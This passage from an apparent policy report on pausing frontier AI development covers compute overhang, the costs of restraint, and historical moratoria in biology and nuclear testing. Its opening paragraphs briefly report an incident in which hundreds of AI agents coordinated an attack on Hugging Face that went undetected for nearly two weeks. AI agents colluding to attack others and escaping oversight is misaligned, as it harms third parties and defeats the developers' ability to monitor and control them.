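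Events since then partly support Belrose. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers could hardly have studied that kind of cooperation in GPT-4, so they would know much less about how groups of capable agents go wrong if everyone had stopped there in 2023, as the open letter asked.

However, nobody would have had to deal with those agents either, and the incident shows how much researchers still have to learn from existing models. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote in *We're not ready* that researchers could learn a lot from the models they already had (Karnofsky, 2023). They can learn more from the models of 2026, which are more capable and can misbehave in more ways. Most plans would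 also let companies keep serving customers, so researchers could go on learning from everyday use.

Belrose's objection therefore counts more against a long halt than a short one. Researchers could probably spend a year or two on existing models without running out of useful questions, but after ten years they might understand those models very well but still not know which findings applied to stronger ones. The September proposal to delete GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models would make this problem worse by removing the best models to study.

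The objection also assumes that safety research is mainly experimental. One supporter of a halt thought that the most promising work, by MIRI and a few independent researchers, would need almost no computing power for decades. Someone who agrees can accept a complete halt without much worry. Others need an exception for experiments, and PauseAI would let researchers study bigger systems in approved training runs if their safety could be assured. But that approval depends partly on knowledge that the runs are supposed to provide. Increasing capability in small steps would help, because researchers could use what they learned from one model to judge whether the next was safe to train.

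### How an overhang builds up

The web spread quickly in the 1990s because people already had computers and modems, as Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* recalls. An AI pause could prepare for a similar jump:

1. Governments ban large training runs, but factories keep making chips and engineers keep improving them.
2. Companies buy the chips to serve customers. The chips aren't idle, but their owners could switch them to training.
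3. Researchers find better methods in small experiments and save them for later.
4. The pause ends or collapses. Companies combine the new chips and methods in a single training run, and the next model is much more capable than the last.

Belrose estimated the effect of better hardware alone. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. More chips and better methods would add to that. For a five-year pause, the table uses Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months. It also uses a threefold yearly improvement in methods, which a research ban might slow by half.

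| During a five-year pause | Growth in compute | Gain from methods | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows down | 1,024 times | 243 times | About 250,000 times |
| A research ban halves progress in methods | 1,024 times | 16 times | About 16,000 times |
| The ban applies, and compute grows only as fast as it gets cheaper | 4 times | 16 times | About 62 times |
| The ban applies, and the stock of chips stays fixed | None | 16 times | 16 times |

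Even the first row doesn't mean that a pause would give the world more capable AI than it would otherwise have had by then. Without a pause, companies would have had the same chips and methods, and would have learned more about using them. The harm comes from skipping the intermediate models, so an overhang makes a pause counterproductive only if the lessons from those models would have been worth more than the safety research and preparation done during the pause. That is probably the case if nobody uses the time well.

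The best protection against a surge in AI progress after a pause is to limit everything that would accumulate during it. PauseAI proposes pausing relevant improvements in chips and algorithms as well as training. Karnofsky warned in 2023 that banning only large training runs could lead to much faster progress than before, and a more intense international race, once the ban ended. It might end because companies found a way round it, because governments accepted safety measures that only looked good, or because people decided that its supporters had raised a false alarm. PauseAI also says that nobody should restart until AI is safe, but that condition would not help if the pause collapsed early.

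Plan A would instead let capability rise along with chips in the years before its main pause, so that less of an overhang built up. But it would also have both countries build many new data centres, which would help the supervised projects stay well ahead of secret ones. Its planners think this is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious concern, inspections are reliable and the data centres could really be destroyed if the deal collapsed. The MIRI draft's ban on research would slow the development of new methods, but countries would keep their chips, so it would remove only part of the overhang.

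### What restraint could cost

Carlsmith worries most that international restraint could concentrate power, and that democracies could unwisely give up ground to authoritarian governments. A badly run pause might also cause a backlash without making anyone safer, which would make a better pause harder to get later.

The risk of concentrated power is greatest when a pause includes a way to approve new AI, because whoever gives the approval gains control over the technology. PauseAI opposes putting all development in one organisation for this reason. Approval may also require countries to share their algorithms, and Carlsmith expects it will be hard to persuade them. Plan A avoids this problem by making companies publish their methods, whereas Christiano's pause would help companies keep them secret. A government that had just spent a year protecting its companies' secrets might be reluctant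 to show them to foreign inspectors. Carlsmith notes that security may be so poor that rivals can get the secrets anyway, in which case sharing them would give away less.

A simple halt gives nobody the power to approve new AI, although governments would still need powers to enforce it. It postpones the question of who should decide when AI is safe enough for development to continue. Carlsmith supports at least "building the brakes", so that governments can slow AI down if they get stronger evidence of danger. Settling approval rules at the same time would be harder, but governments might have little time to do it later if the halt began to fail.

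## Earlier moratoria in biology

Biologists have halted research several times before anyone had written rules to replace the halt. None of these cases involved an industry as large as AI, but the scientists and officials had to settle much the same questions as people planning an AI pause: what to stop, who could stop it, how to check compliance, and when to start again.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. To copy it, they put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that altered bacteria would escape and spread new diseases. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already given up a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. Time's *Doomsday* describes Berg's shock on learning that other scientists were asking for materials for the same kind of experiment.

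In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists around the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked colleagues to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop.

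The letter set no end date for the halt, which was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. But the signatories planned the next steps. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the following year. They admitted that their concern was about potential rather than demonstrated risks, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

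Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium. Many scientists protested against it, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed". That is plausible for university scientists, who gain little from an experiment until they publish it, because publishing would have revealed that they had broken the moratorium. The description is weaker evidence about secret laboratories. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a hidden biological weapons programme whose scientists later made antibiotic-resistant strains of dangerous bacteria. They had probably done little of this work by 1975, but a request published in a journal would not have stopped them.

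The meeting took place on schedule in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists and some lawyers. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead if the safeguards matched the estimated risk. They described four levels of containment. At the lowest, scientists would wear lab coats and not eat or smoke in the laboratory. At the highest, they would work behind air locks and shower on the way out. The participants still wanted to postpone a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make harmful products.

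They also found a technical solution, which was to breed bacteria that grow poorly outside a laboratory. Berg and colleagues thought this could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Some of these bacteria would be available soon, and the participants agreed to share them freely. AI safety researchers have no comparable method that would let companies resume training with most of the danger removed.

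In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that bound the scientists it funded. The moratorium lasted seven months if it ended at Asilomar, or almost two years if it ended with the guidelines, as Grady (2012) counts it in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*. The NIH started relaxing the guidelines in 1978 as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe, but did not propose replacing them until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

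Because the hazards turned out to be smaller than feared, the lack of accidents doesn't show that the halt prevented any. The case is better evidence that scientists can stop specific experiments for a few months and agree on how to resume. But not everyone accepted the scientists' decision. Soon after the NIH guidelines appeared, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments. A committee of residents studied the question, and in early 1977 the city let the work go ahead under the city's own rules.

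### Transmissible bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed many of those known to have caught it but rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. On the advice of a biosecurity board, the US government asked two journals not to publish the details, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

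On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012) explains that they would stop making H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals and stop experimenting with those that already spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research could continue. As in 1974, the researchers themselves called the halt, and nobody checked that they kept to it, though few laboratories could do this work.

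The researchers planned to use the 60 days to explain the benefits of the research and the safety measures already in place. This was an odd use of a pause, because it assumed that critics would be satisfied once they understood the work. Critics were not satisfied, and the researchers extended the pause so that governments could review the safety rules. By autumn, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that some countries had met the conditions and others were close.

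The halt ended in January 2013, after about a year. *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues) said it was ending because some countries had met its aims and others nearly had. The United States was among those that had not finished, so the paper asked scientists working there, or elsewhere with American funding, to keep waiting. The US government published new rules in February (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*).

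The researchers paused for six times as long as they had promised. But the same people who carried out the experiments also called the halt and decided when conditions were good enough to resume, much as AI companies now do with their own thresholds. The pause also covered only experiments, not publication, and both journals published the full papers while it was in force. *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw* (Butler, 2012) reported fears that more laboratories would take up the work when the pause ended, making an accidental release more likely. AI plans that publish new methods while restricting their use run a similar risk.

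### The American funding pause of 2014

During 2014, American government laboratories had several accidents with dangerous pathogens. On 17 October the government announced that it would stop releasing new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The notice (U.S. Government, 2014) covered experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily between them through the air.

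This scope was narrow enough for officials to apply. An accompanying Q&A from the U.S. Government (2014) explains that computer models, experiments on isolated genes and routine tracking of flu strains could continue. The NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect and wrote to the scientists in charge. The final count was 21. The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently necessary for public health or national security, and 10 of the 21 projects received exemptions before the pause ended.

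The government could enforce the halt only as far as its funding agreements allowed. It stopped the affected work it funded through contracts, but for grant-funded work already under way, it could only ask scientists to pause voluntarily. It asked the same of scientists it did not fund. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed.

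Officials had planned the end of the pause with unusual care. An advisory board would spend six months writing recommendations while the National Academies held public meetings. The government would then take three months to turn the recommendations into a policy, and the pause would end when it adopted that policy. The whole process was supposed to take less than a year, but the board took 19 months to finish its recommendations, and the pause lasted 38 months, until December 2017.

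Under the policy that replaced it, officials would review proposed experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen before deciding whether to fund them. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported complaints that the reviews happened largely in secret and ignored research that the US government didn't fund. The delay and the complaints suggest that scheduling a decision is easier than agreeing on one. Wolinetz (2024) told the US Senate that policy seldom moves as fast as science and that oversight therefore needs to be flexible.

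### The executive order of 2025

On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered another halt, this time to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". Universities had spent a year preparing for an earlier set of rules that would have taken effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

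The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), was much broader than the pause of 2014. It covered experiments on any infectious agent or toxin, rather than a list of viruses, and named seven possible outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, weakening the effect of a vaccine, changing which animals a pathogen can infect or reviving an extinct one. It applied only if the outcome could have "significant societal consequences", which the order didn't define. The suspension would last at least until a new policy was ready, which officials had 120 days to write.

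In June the NIH announced that it would end support for such projects in countries of concern, including China, and in countries with weak oversight, and suspend the rest (NIH, 2025). It then had to decide which projects the order covered. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards by July, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. A senior NIH official had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous new epidemic. Some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies and didn't use pathogens directly, according to a Chinese translation of a report from *Science* (虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026).

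The new policy was due within 120 days, on 2 September 2025, but took 441 days and came out on 20 July 2026. It turned part of the suspension into a permanent ban. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars government funding for research that seeks one of the seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if the consequences could be serious. If an experiment only has the potential to lead to one of these outcomes, an independent body must review it first. The suspension, including that of the 40 projects, continues until this body exists and agencies have issued their guidance, which was due in mid-November 2026.

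The policy has the most detailed checks of any of these cases. Scientists must state in writing whether their research is covered, and their institutions must certify the statement. When scientists state that a project is not covered, the review body may audit up to a quarter of those statements each year. If an experiment unexpectedly produces one of the banned outcomes, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal money for up to five years. That would be a severe penalty for most university biologists, so even a small chance of an audit might deter them from breaking the rules.

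The weak point is the definition. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thought officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results. AI developers have the same difficulty with a rule based on what a model will be able to do. The American Society for Microbiology thought the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers wanted the government to fund safer laboratories instead (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

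A plan can be long and still leave people unsure what it forbids. The policy is 12 pages long. The 1974 letter fits on one page of *Science*, but a biologist who read it could tell fairly easily which experiments to postpone.

### Heritable gene editing

CRISPR, which biologists developed in 2012, made it much easier to edit genes. Doctors can use it to treat a patient without affecting the patient's children, but a baby born from an edited embryo may later pass the changes on. In December 2015, scientists from the American, British and Chinese national academies held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, chaired the organising committee.

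The committee's closing statement allowed laboratory research on embryos but called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. The statement had a clear scope but no date, no way to measure consensus and no penalty, and it left enforcement to each country. The Statement on Superintelligence ten years later has nearly the same two conditions and the same gaps.

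Less than three years after the summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none had publicly warned about them. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

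In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg but not Baltimore, published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* in *Nature*. They proposed that governments allow no births from edited embryos for a fixed period of perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it first gave about two years' public notice, discussed the plan with other countries, explained publicly why the use was justified, and established that its own society broadly agreed. Each country would decide for itself, so one that objected to gene editing could not hold up the others indefinitely.

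This plan was more complete than the 2015 statement, and it answered the fear that a moratorium would become permanent. Governments did not adopt it, but if they had, the fixed period would have ended in about 2024. In May 2025, two scientific societies for gene and cell therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year moratorium because they thought the technique was still unsafe. By their standards, the period proposed in 2019 would have ended too early.

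The industry group had little to lose. Its members mostly develop treatments that don't affect a patient's children, and a scandal over edited babies could damage their business. An AI company that supports a pause would give up its next product. Some investors did want to develop heritable editing. Later in 2025, a new American company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether such editing could be done safely.

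National law has probably done more than any of these appeals. Since December 2015, Congress has used budget laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would create edited babies. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. These bans make it hard to sell the procedure openly, though someone could still attempt it.

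### Mirror bacteria

The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins in living things are built from the left-handed form of their components, and DNA from the right-handed form. A mirror bacterium would have every molecule reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in *Science*, that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill bacteria would probably be unable to infect it either. The scientists thought it would take at least a decade before anyone could make one.

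Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life. The group wanted no one to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary, and asked funders not to support attempts. The article came with a supporting 299-page technical report and, like the 1974 letter, a plan for further discussion. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to debate what to restrict.

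The hardest question was how early in the research restrictions should begin. Mirror versions of single molecules could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would produce such molecules cheaply but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. A ban on superintelligence raises the same question, since most of the steps towards it also lead to useful products.

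By 2026 the warning had affected government policy. The US policy issued that July bars federal money for creating mirror organisms, but the provision is a one-line footnote that doesn't define them or mention the steps toward creating them. When the policy came out, no government had banned the work by law, and some scientists thought a ban was premature. It is too soon to know whether the halt will last. Scientists gave up very little by agreeing to it, since nobody had a mirror bacterium to study or sell.

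### Whether clearer plans had better results

| Halt | Who started it | How anyone could check | Plan for the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of recombinant DNA experiment, 1974 | Scientists in the field | Publications and reputation | A conference early in 1975 | Scientists complied; containment rules replaced it after 7 to 23 months |
| Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, 2012 | The researchers doing it | Publications; few laboratories | 60 days | Researchers complied for about a year |
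| Federal money for some work on flu, SARS and MERS, 2014 | US government | Review of funded projects | A new policy in under a year | A review framework replaced it after 38 months |
| Federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, 2025 | US president | Review of funded projects; later, written statements and audits | A new policy in 120 days | Policy after 441 days made part of the halt permanent |
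| Births from edited embryos, 2015 | Summit organisers | National regulators | Safety and social consensus, with no date | One scientist broke it within three years |
| Creating mirror bacteria, 2024 | Scientists, some in the field | Funders | New evidence, with no date | US funding ban in 2026; too early to judge |

The table omits the 2019 and 2025 calls for a gene-editing moratorium because no government put them into effect. Both had a clear scope and a planned length, so detail was not enough to get them adopted.

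Among the halts that did start, those of 1974, 2012 and 2014 had both a clear scope and a planned route to an end. In all three, people mostly complied and new rules eventually followed. The gene-editing statement of 2015 had no timetable, and a scientist broke it. The order of 2025 had a timetable but a vague scope, and it stopped research that probably wasn't dangerous. This looks like a point in favour of detailed plans, but with three good results out of five, chance alone would give the good results to exactly those three cases one time in ten:

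1 ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 ÷ 6) = 1/10

Even that is too generous, because it assumes the cases are independent, but the later scientists knew about Asilomar and some had been there. It also assumes that whoever classified the cases didn't know how they turned out. A different judge might call the 2014 pause a failure, because it lasted more than three times as long as planned and critics disliked what replaced it. Something other than the plans may also explain the pattern. When a danger comes from one kind of experiment in a few laboratories, it is easier both to describe what should stop and to get people to stop.

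The record on timing is more useful. Of the four halts with a timetable, only the one in the 1974 letter kept to it, and that timetable covered only a meeting. The other three took between three and six times as long as planned. When the time ran out in biology, the halt continued until someone replaced it. Under Finke's proposal, an AI pause would end by default, so if writing the conditions for relaxing it took three times as long as planned, the pause would end before they were finished. A pause that continued by default would avoid this problem, but it could keep restrictions in place for years after they had stopped being useful, as may have happened with some of the tuberculosis projects.

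### How AI differs

The 11 scientists who signed the 1974 letter ran or influenced many of the laboratories that could do the experiments. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* included some executives, but they didn't stop any work. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so their number is not the main obstacle to a pause. Each answers to investors and customers as well as its own researchers, and the US and Chinese governments both have an interest in what it does.

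Far less money was also at stake. At Asilomar, Berg and colleagues could say that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet, and Genentech, the first big company to use it, was founded only the next year. A scientist who waited seven months lost some time on a paper. AI companies have spent enormous sums on data centres, which they expect revenue from newer models to cover. The closest parallel in biology is mirror life, but only because scientists stopped a decade before there was anything to sell, which is no longer possible for AI.

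Governments had also renounced biological weapons in a treaty that opened for signature in 1972, so by 1974 no signatory could openly argue that it needed recombinant DNA to make them. A government might still cheat, as the Soviet Union did. Armed forces already use AI openly, and no treaty forbids it, so officials can defend faster development on national security grounds. This is a reason to expect much less voluntary restraint between the United States and China than there was among university biologists.

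Funders did much of the enforcing in biology. The NIH could stop paying for an experiment without sending an inspector, and most university laboratories could not afford to lose its support. It had little power over privately funded research, and in 2026 the White House still thought it would need a new law to stop all of it. Private investors pay for nearly all frontier AI, so a pause enforced through public funding would miss almost the whole field. One rule in the American policy of 2026 might carry over to AI. Any institution that takes federal money for the life sciences has to report its privately funded dangerous research too. A government could put a similar condition in its contracts with AI companies, although a company could refuse the contract.

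Chipmakers may be AI's closest equivalent to the funders of biology research, since frontier companies depend on them. Large training runs are also easier to detect than gene editing, which He Jiankui did with only a small team and a fertility clinic's help. None of the halts in biology used inspections on the scale that AI planners propose, so these cases can't show whether such inspections would work.

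## The nuclear test moratorium and the nuclear freeze campaign

Unlike biologists, who could mostly trust one another to stop, the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other. Before they halted nuclear tests in 1958, they therefore asked scientists how each side could detect cheating by the other. In 1980 American campaigners for a nuclear freeze instead started with a demand short enough to fit on a ballot paper.

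### The network designed in Geneva

By the mid-1950s many people feared radioactive fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing first and arrange controls later, while the United States wanted controls first (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). In July 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out what a monitoring system would need.

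Tests in the air or the ocean were fairly easy to detect because they send out sound waves and radioactive debris. A deep underground test produces only seismic waves, much like those of a small earthquake. The experts had data from just one such test, an American explosion in 1957 with the force of 1,700 tons of TNT, or 1.7 kilotons. They hoped to recognise explosions by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it first moves down at some stations.

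The number of stations depended on the smallest explosion the network had to identify. The Americans calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events as small as one kiloton, and the Soviets proposed 100 to 110. They settled on a British design with 160 to 170 stations on land, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, perhaps 20 to 100 a year.

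This work widened what the two sides could agree on. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for the CIA, Scoville lists three major Soviet concessions: foreign observers on sampling flights over Soviet territory, 15 to 20 control posts inside the country, and, in principle, inspections. The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year once treaty talks began on 31 October.

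The experts did not settle who could order an inspection. The West wanted an inspection after every unidentified event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case and each country to have a veto. The MIRI draft would let the United States or China block a challenge inspection, which is close to the old Soviet position.

### A halt without a treaty

All three nuclear powers hurried to test before the deadline. The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after it, as Eisenhower complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). The three countries then stopped testing for almost three years.

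In January 1959 the American negotiators brought Geneva new data from further underground tests, which suggested that the planned network would reach its 90% standard only for explosions above about 20 kilotons, four times the agreed size. An Air Force seismologist told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion, but Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero.

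American physicists also described a way to cheat, called decoupling, in which a country would explode a bomb in a huge underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. The Soviets asked why anyone serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. The physicists thought decoupling might weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, but an American review panel thought a factor of ten more likely. The largest reduction on record is a factor of 70, in salt, and in hard rock it would be 20 to 40 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

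The agreed design now became an obstacle. Time reported that the Americans had come to regret it, while the Soviets treated it as their own and for months refused to listen to the new evidence. The two sides also argued about who would staff the control posts and, in September 1960, about whether seven of them should be in Australia, a dispute covered in the news report *Control Posts Considered*.

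They might have agreed on a partial ban. In February 1960 the United States proposed to prohibit underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude, m, of 4.75 or more, and in March the Soviet Union accepted that threshold if both sides would also refrain from smaller tests for a time. American experts related magnitude to the explosive yield, Y, in kilotons by

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

which makes 4.75 equivalent to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements showed that it was about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, because rock differs from place to place. The same number would have restricted Soviet tests four times as tightly as American ones, and neither government knew it. A FLOP threshold can be unequal in a similar way if one country has better algorithms than the other.

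Inspections were a bigger obstacle. In 1960 the Americans wanted to visit about 30% of the unidentified events above the threshold, which they thought would mean 20 visits a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets offered three. By August 1962 better earthquake records had cut the American estimate to between 10 and 15 unidentified events a year, so three visits would have covered 20% to 30% of them, close to the share the Americans had first asked for. But by then the Americans also wanted to ban smaller tests, which would produce more suspicious signals, and they asked for eight to ten visits.

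The halt had already ended. Eisenhower had extended it to the end of 1959 and then declared the United States free to resume testing, provided it gave notice first (Eisenhower, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union, citing the French tests and the Berlin crisis, announced that it would test again and began its largest series so far.

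Scoville had predicted in 1958 that the Soviets would break a halt openly rather than risk being caught cheating. Even a finished Geneva network would not have prevented an open break, since it could detect explosions but not preparations for them. An American panel concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the research for the new tests during the halt. The American weapons laboratories, meanwhile, could not even buy cable, in case it looked like preparation. An AI pause that stops large training runs but lets companies prepare for them would probably have the same problem.

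### The treaty of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments more eager to agree on a test ban. When talks over inspections failed again, they gave up on banning underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and finished in ten days. Their treaty has five short articles. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and doesn't mention verification. Each country could watch for such tests with its own instruments from outside the other's borders.

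The treaty could be short and simple because experts had spent five years establishing which tests were easy to detect. It left out underground tests, which mattered most to weapons designers. American military leaders supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued on a large scale. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Fallout decreased greatly, but the treaty did little to slow the development of weapons.

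Seismologists soon found a more reliable way to recognise an explosion, which was to compare the waves that travel through the Earth's interior with those that travel along its surface. When the interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large as an explosion's. By the late 1960s, this method and better instruments had given the United States the monitoring ability it had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. Richards and Zavales think the network would have done about ten times better than that.

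Mistaken technical advice therefore helped to prevent a complete ban, but better data would still have left two other objections. The Soviets feared that inspectors would spy, and Kennedy doubted that two thirds of the Senate would accept a ban on all tests.

### The Group of Scientific Experts and the 1996 treaty

In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, mostly seismologists. They worked for 20 years on how countries could collect and share seismic data, and they organised three worldwide trials. *GSETT 3* (1994) describes the plan for the last of these, a realistic test of the whole system.

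Governments began negotiating a complete ban in January 1994, under a mandate to take the Group's work into account, according to a text published by the Acronym Institute. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was ready two and a half years later. Its monitoring system includes 170 seismic stations, as many as the British had proposed in 1958, but only 50 send data continuously. Those 50 should detect smaller explosions than experts in 1960 expected a network of 170 to detect. The system also has sensors for sound waves and radioactive particles.

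This case is the best evidence in this report that technical preparation can help. The seismologists had a tested design ready when governments wanted one, but they did not create the opportunity. By then the Cold War had ended, the Soviet Union had last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and both already had large arsenals.

Nor could the design bring the treaty into force. India blocked it in Geneva, where every member had to agree, so its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. All 44 countries named in an annex must ratify it before it takes effect. Even if each of them had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would do so is

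0.95^44 ≈ 10%

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents argued that it would make the US arsenal harder to modernise and that rivals could cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

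Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017. The treaty's monitoring network already operates, and works better than the negotiators expected, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). But nobody can order an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

That gap became important in February 2026, when the United States accused China of carrying out a secret test in June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. The treaty's monitoring organisation, CTBTO (2026), replied that it had detected two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far smaller, so the data could not show what had caused them. China denied the accusation, and CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test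 at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing again, but by September 2026 it had not. In 2026, 67 years after physicists in Geneva first raised the problem of decoupled tests, American scientists set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise one (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

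### The nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg was a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm when she learned that the 1963 talks had failed because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow three. She wondered why they had not agreed on five. By 1979 she was studying arms control at MIT, and American peace groups were campaigning for the United States to stop making nuclear weapons unilaterally. Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a halt if it also bound the Soviet Union (Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012)).

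Her four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft that carry them. She explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that she wanted a goal that was "simple, effective and bilateral".

Few people noticed until that November, when voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts backed the idea. Support then spread quickly. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York, and that autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and dozens of cities and counties. About 18 million people voted on it and 10.7 million said yes, according to NukeWatch, a campaign group. All ten states except Arizona approved it.

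The state measures asked for very little. Oregon's required the governor to write to President Reagan in favour of a halt that both sides could check (Matassa, *Oregon awaits the freeze*, 1982). California's was much the same (UC Law SF, 1982). New Jersey's also proposed spending the savings on tax cuts and human services (Ballotpedia, *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*).

| State | Date in 1982 | Yes | Source |
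|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | September | 75.8% | Ballotpedia |
| New Jersey | November | 66.0% | Ballotpedia |
| Oregon | November | 61.5% | Matassa |
| Rhode Island | November | 58.7% | Ballotpedia |
| California | November | 52.3% | UC Law SF |
| Arizona | November | 45.1% | Ballotpedia |

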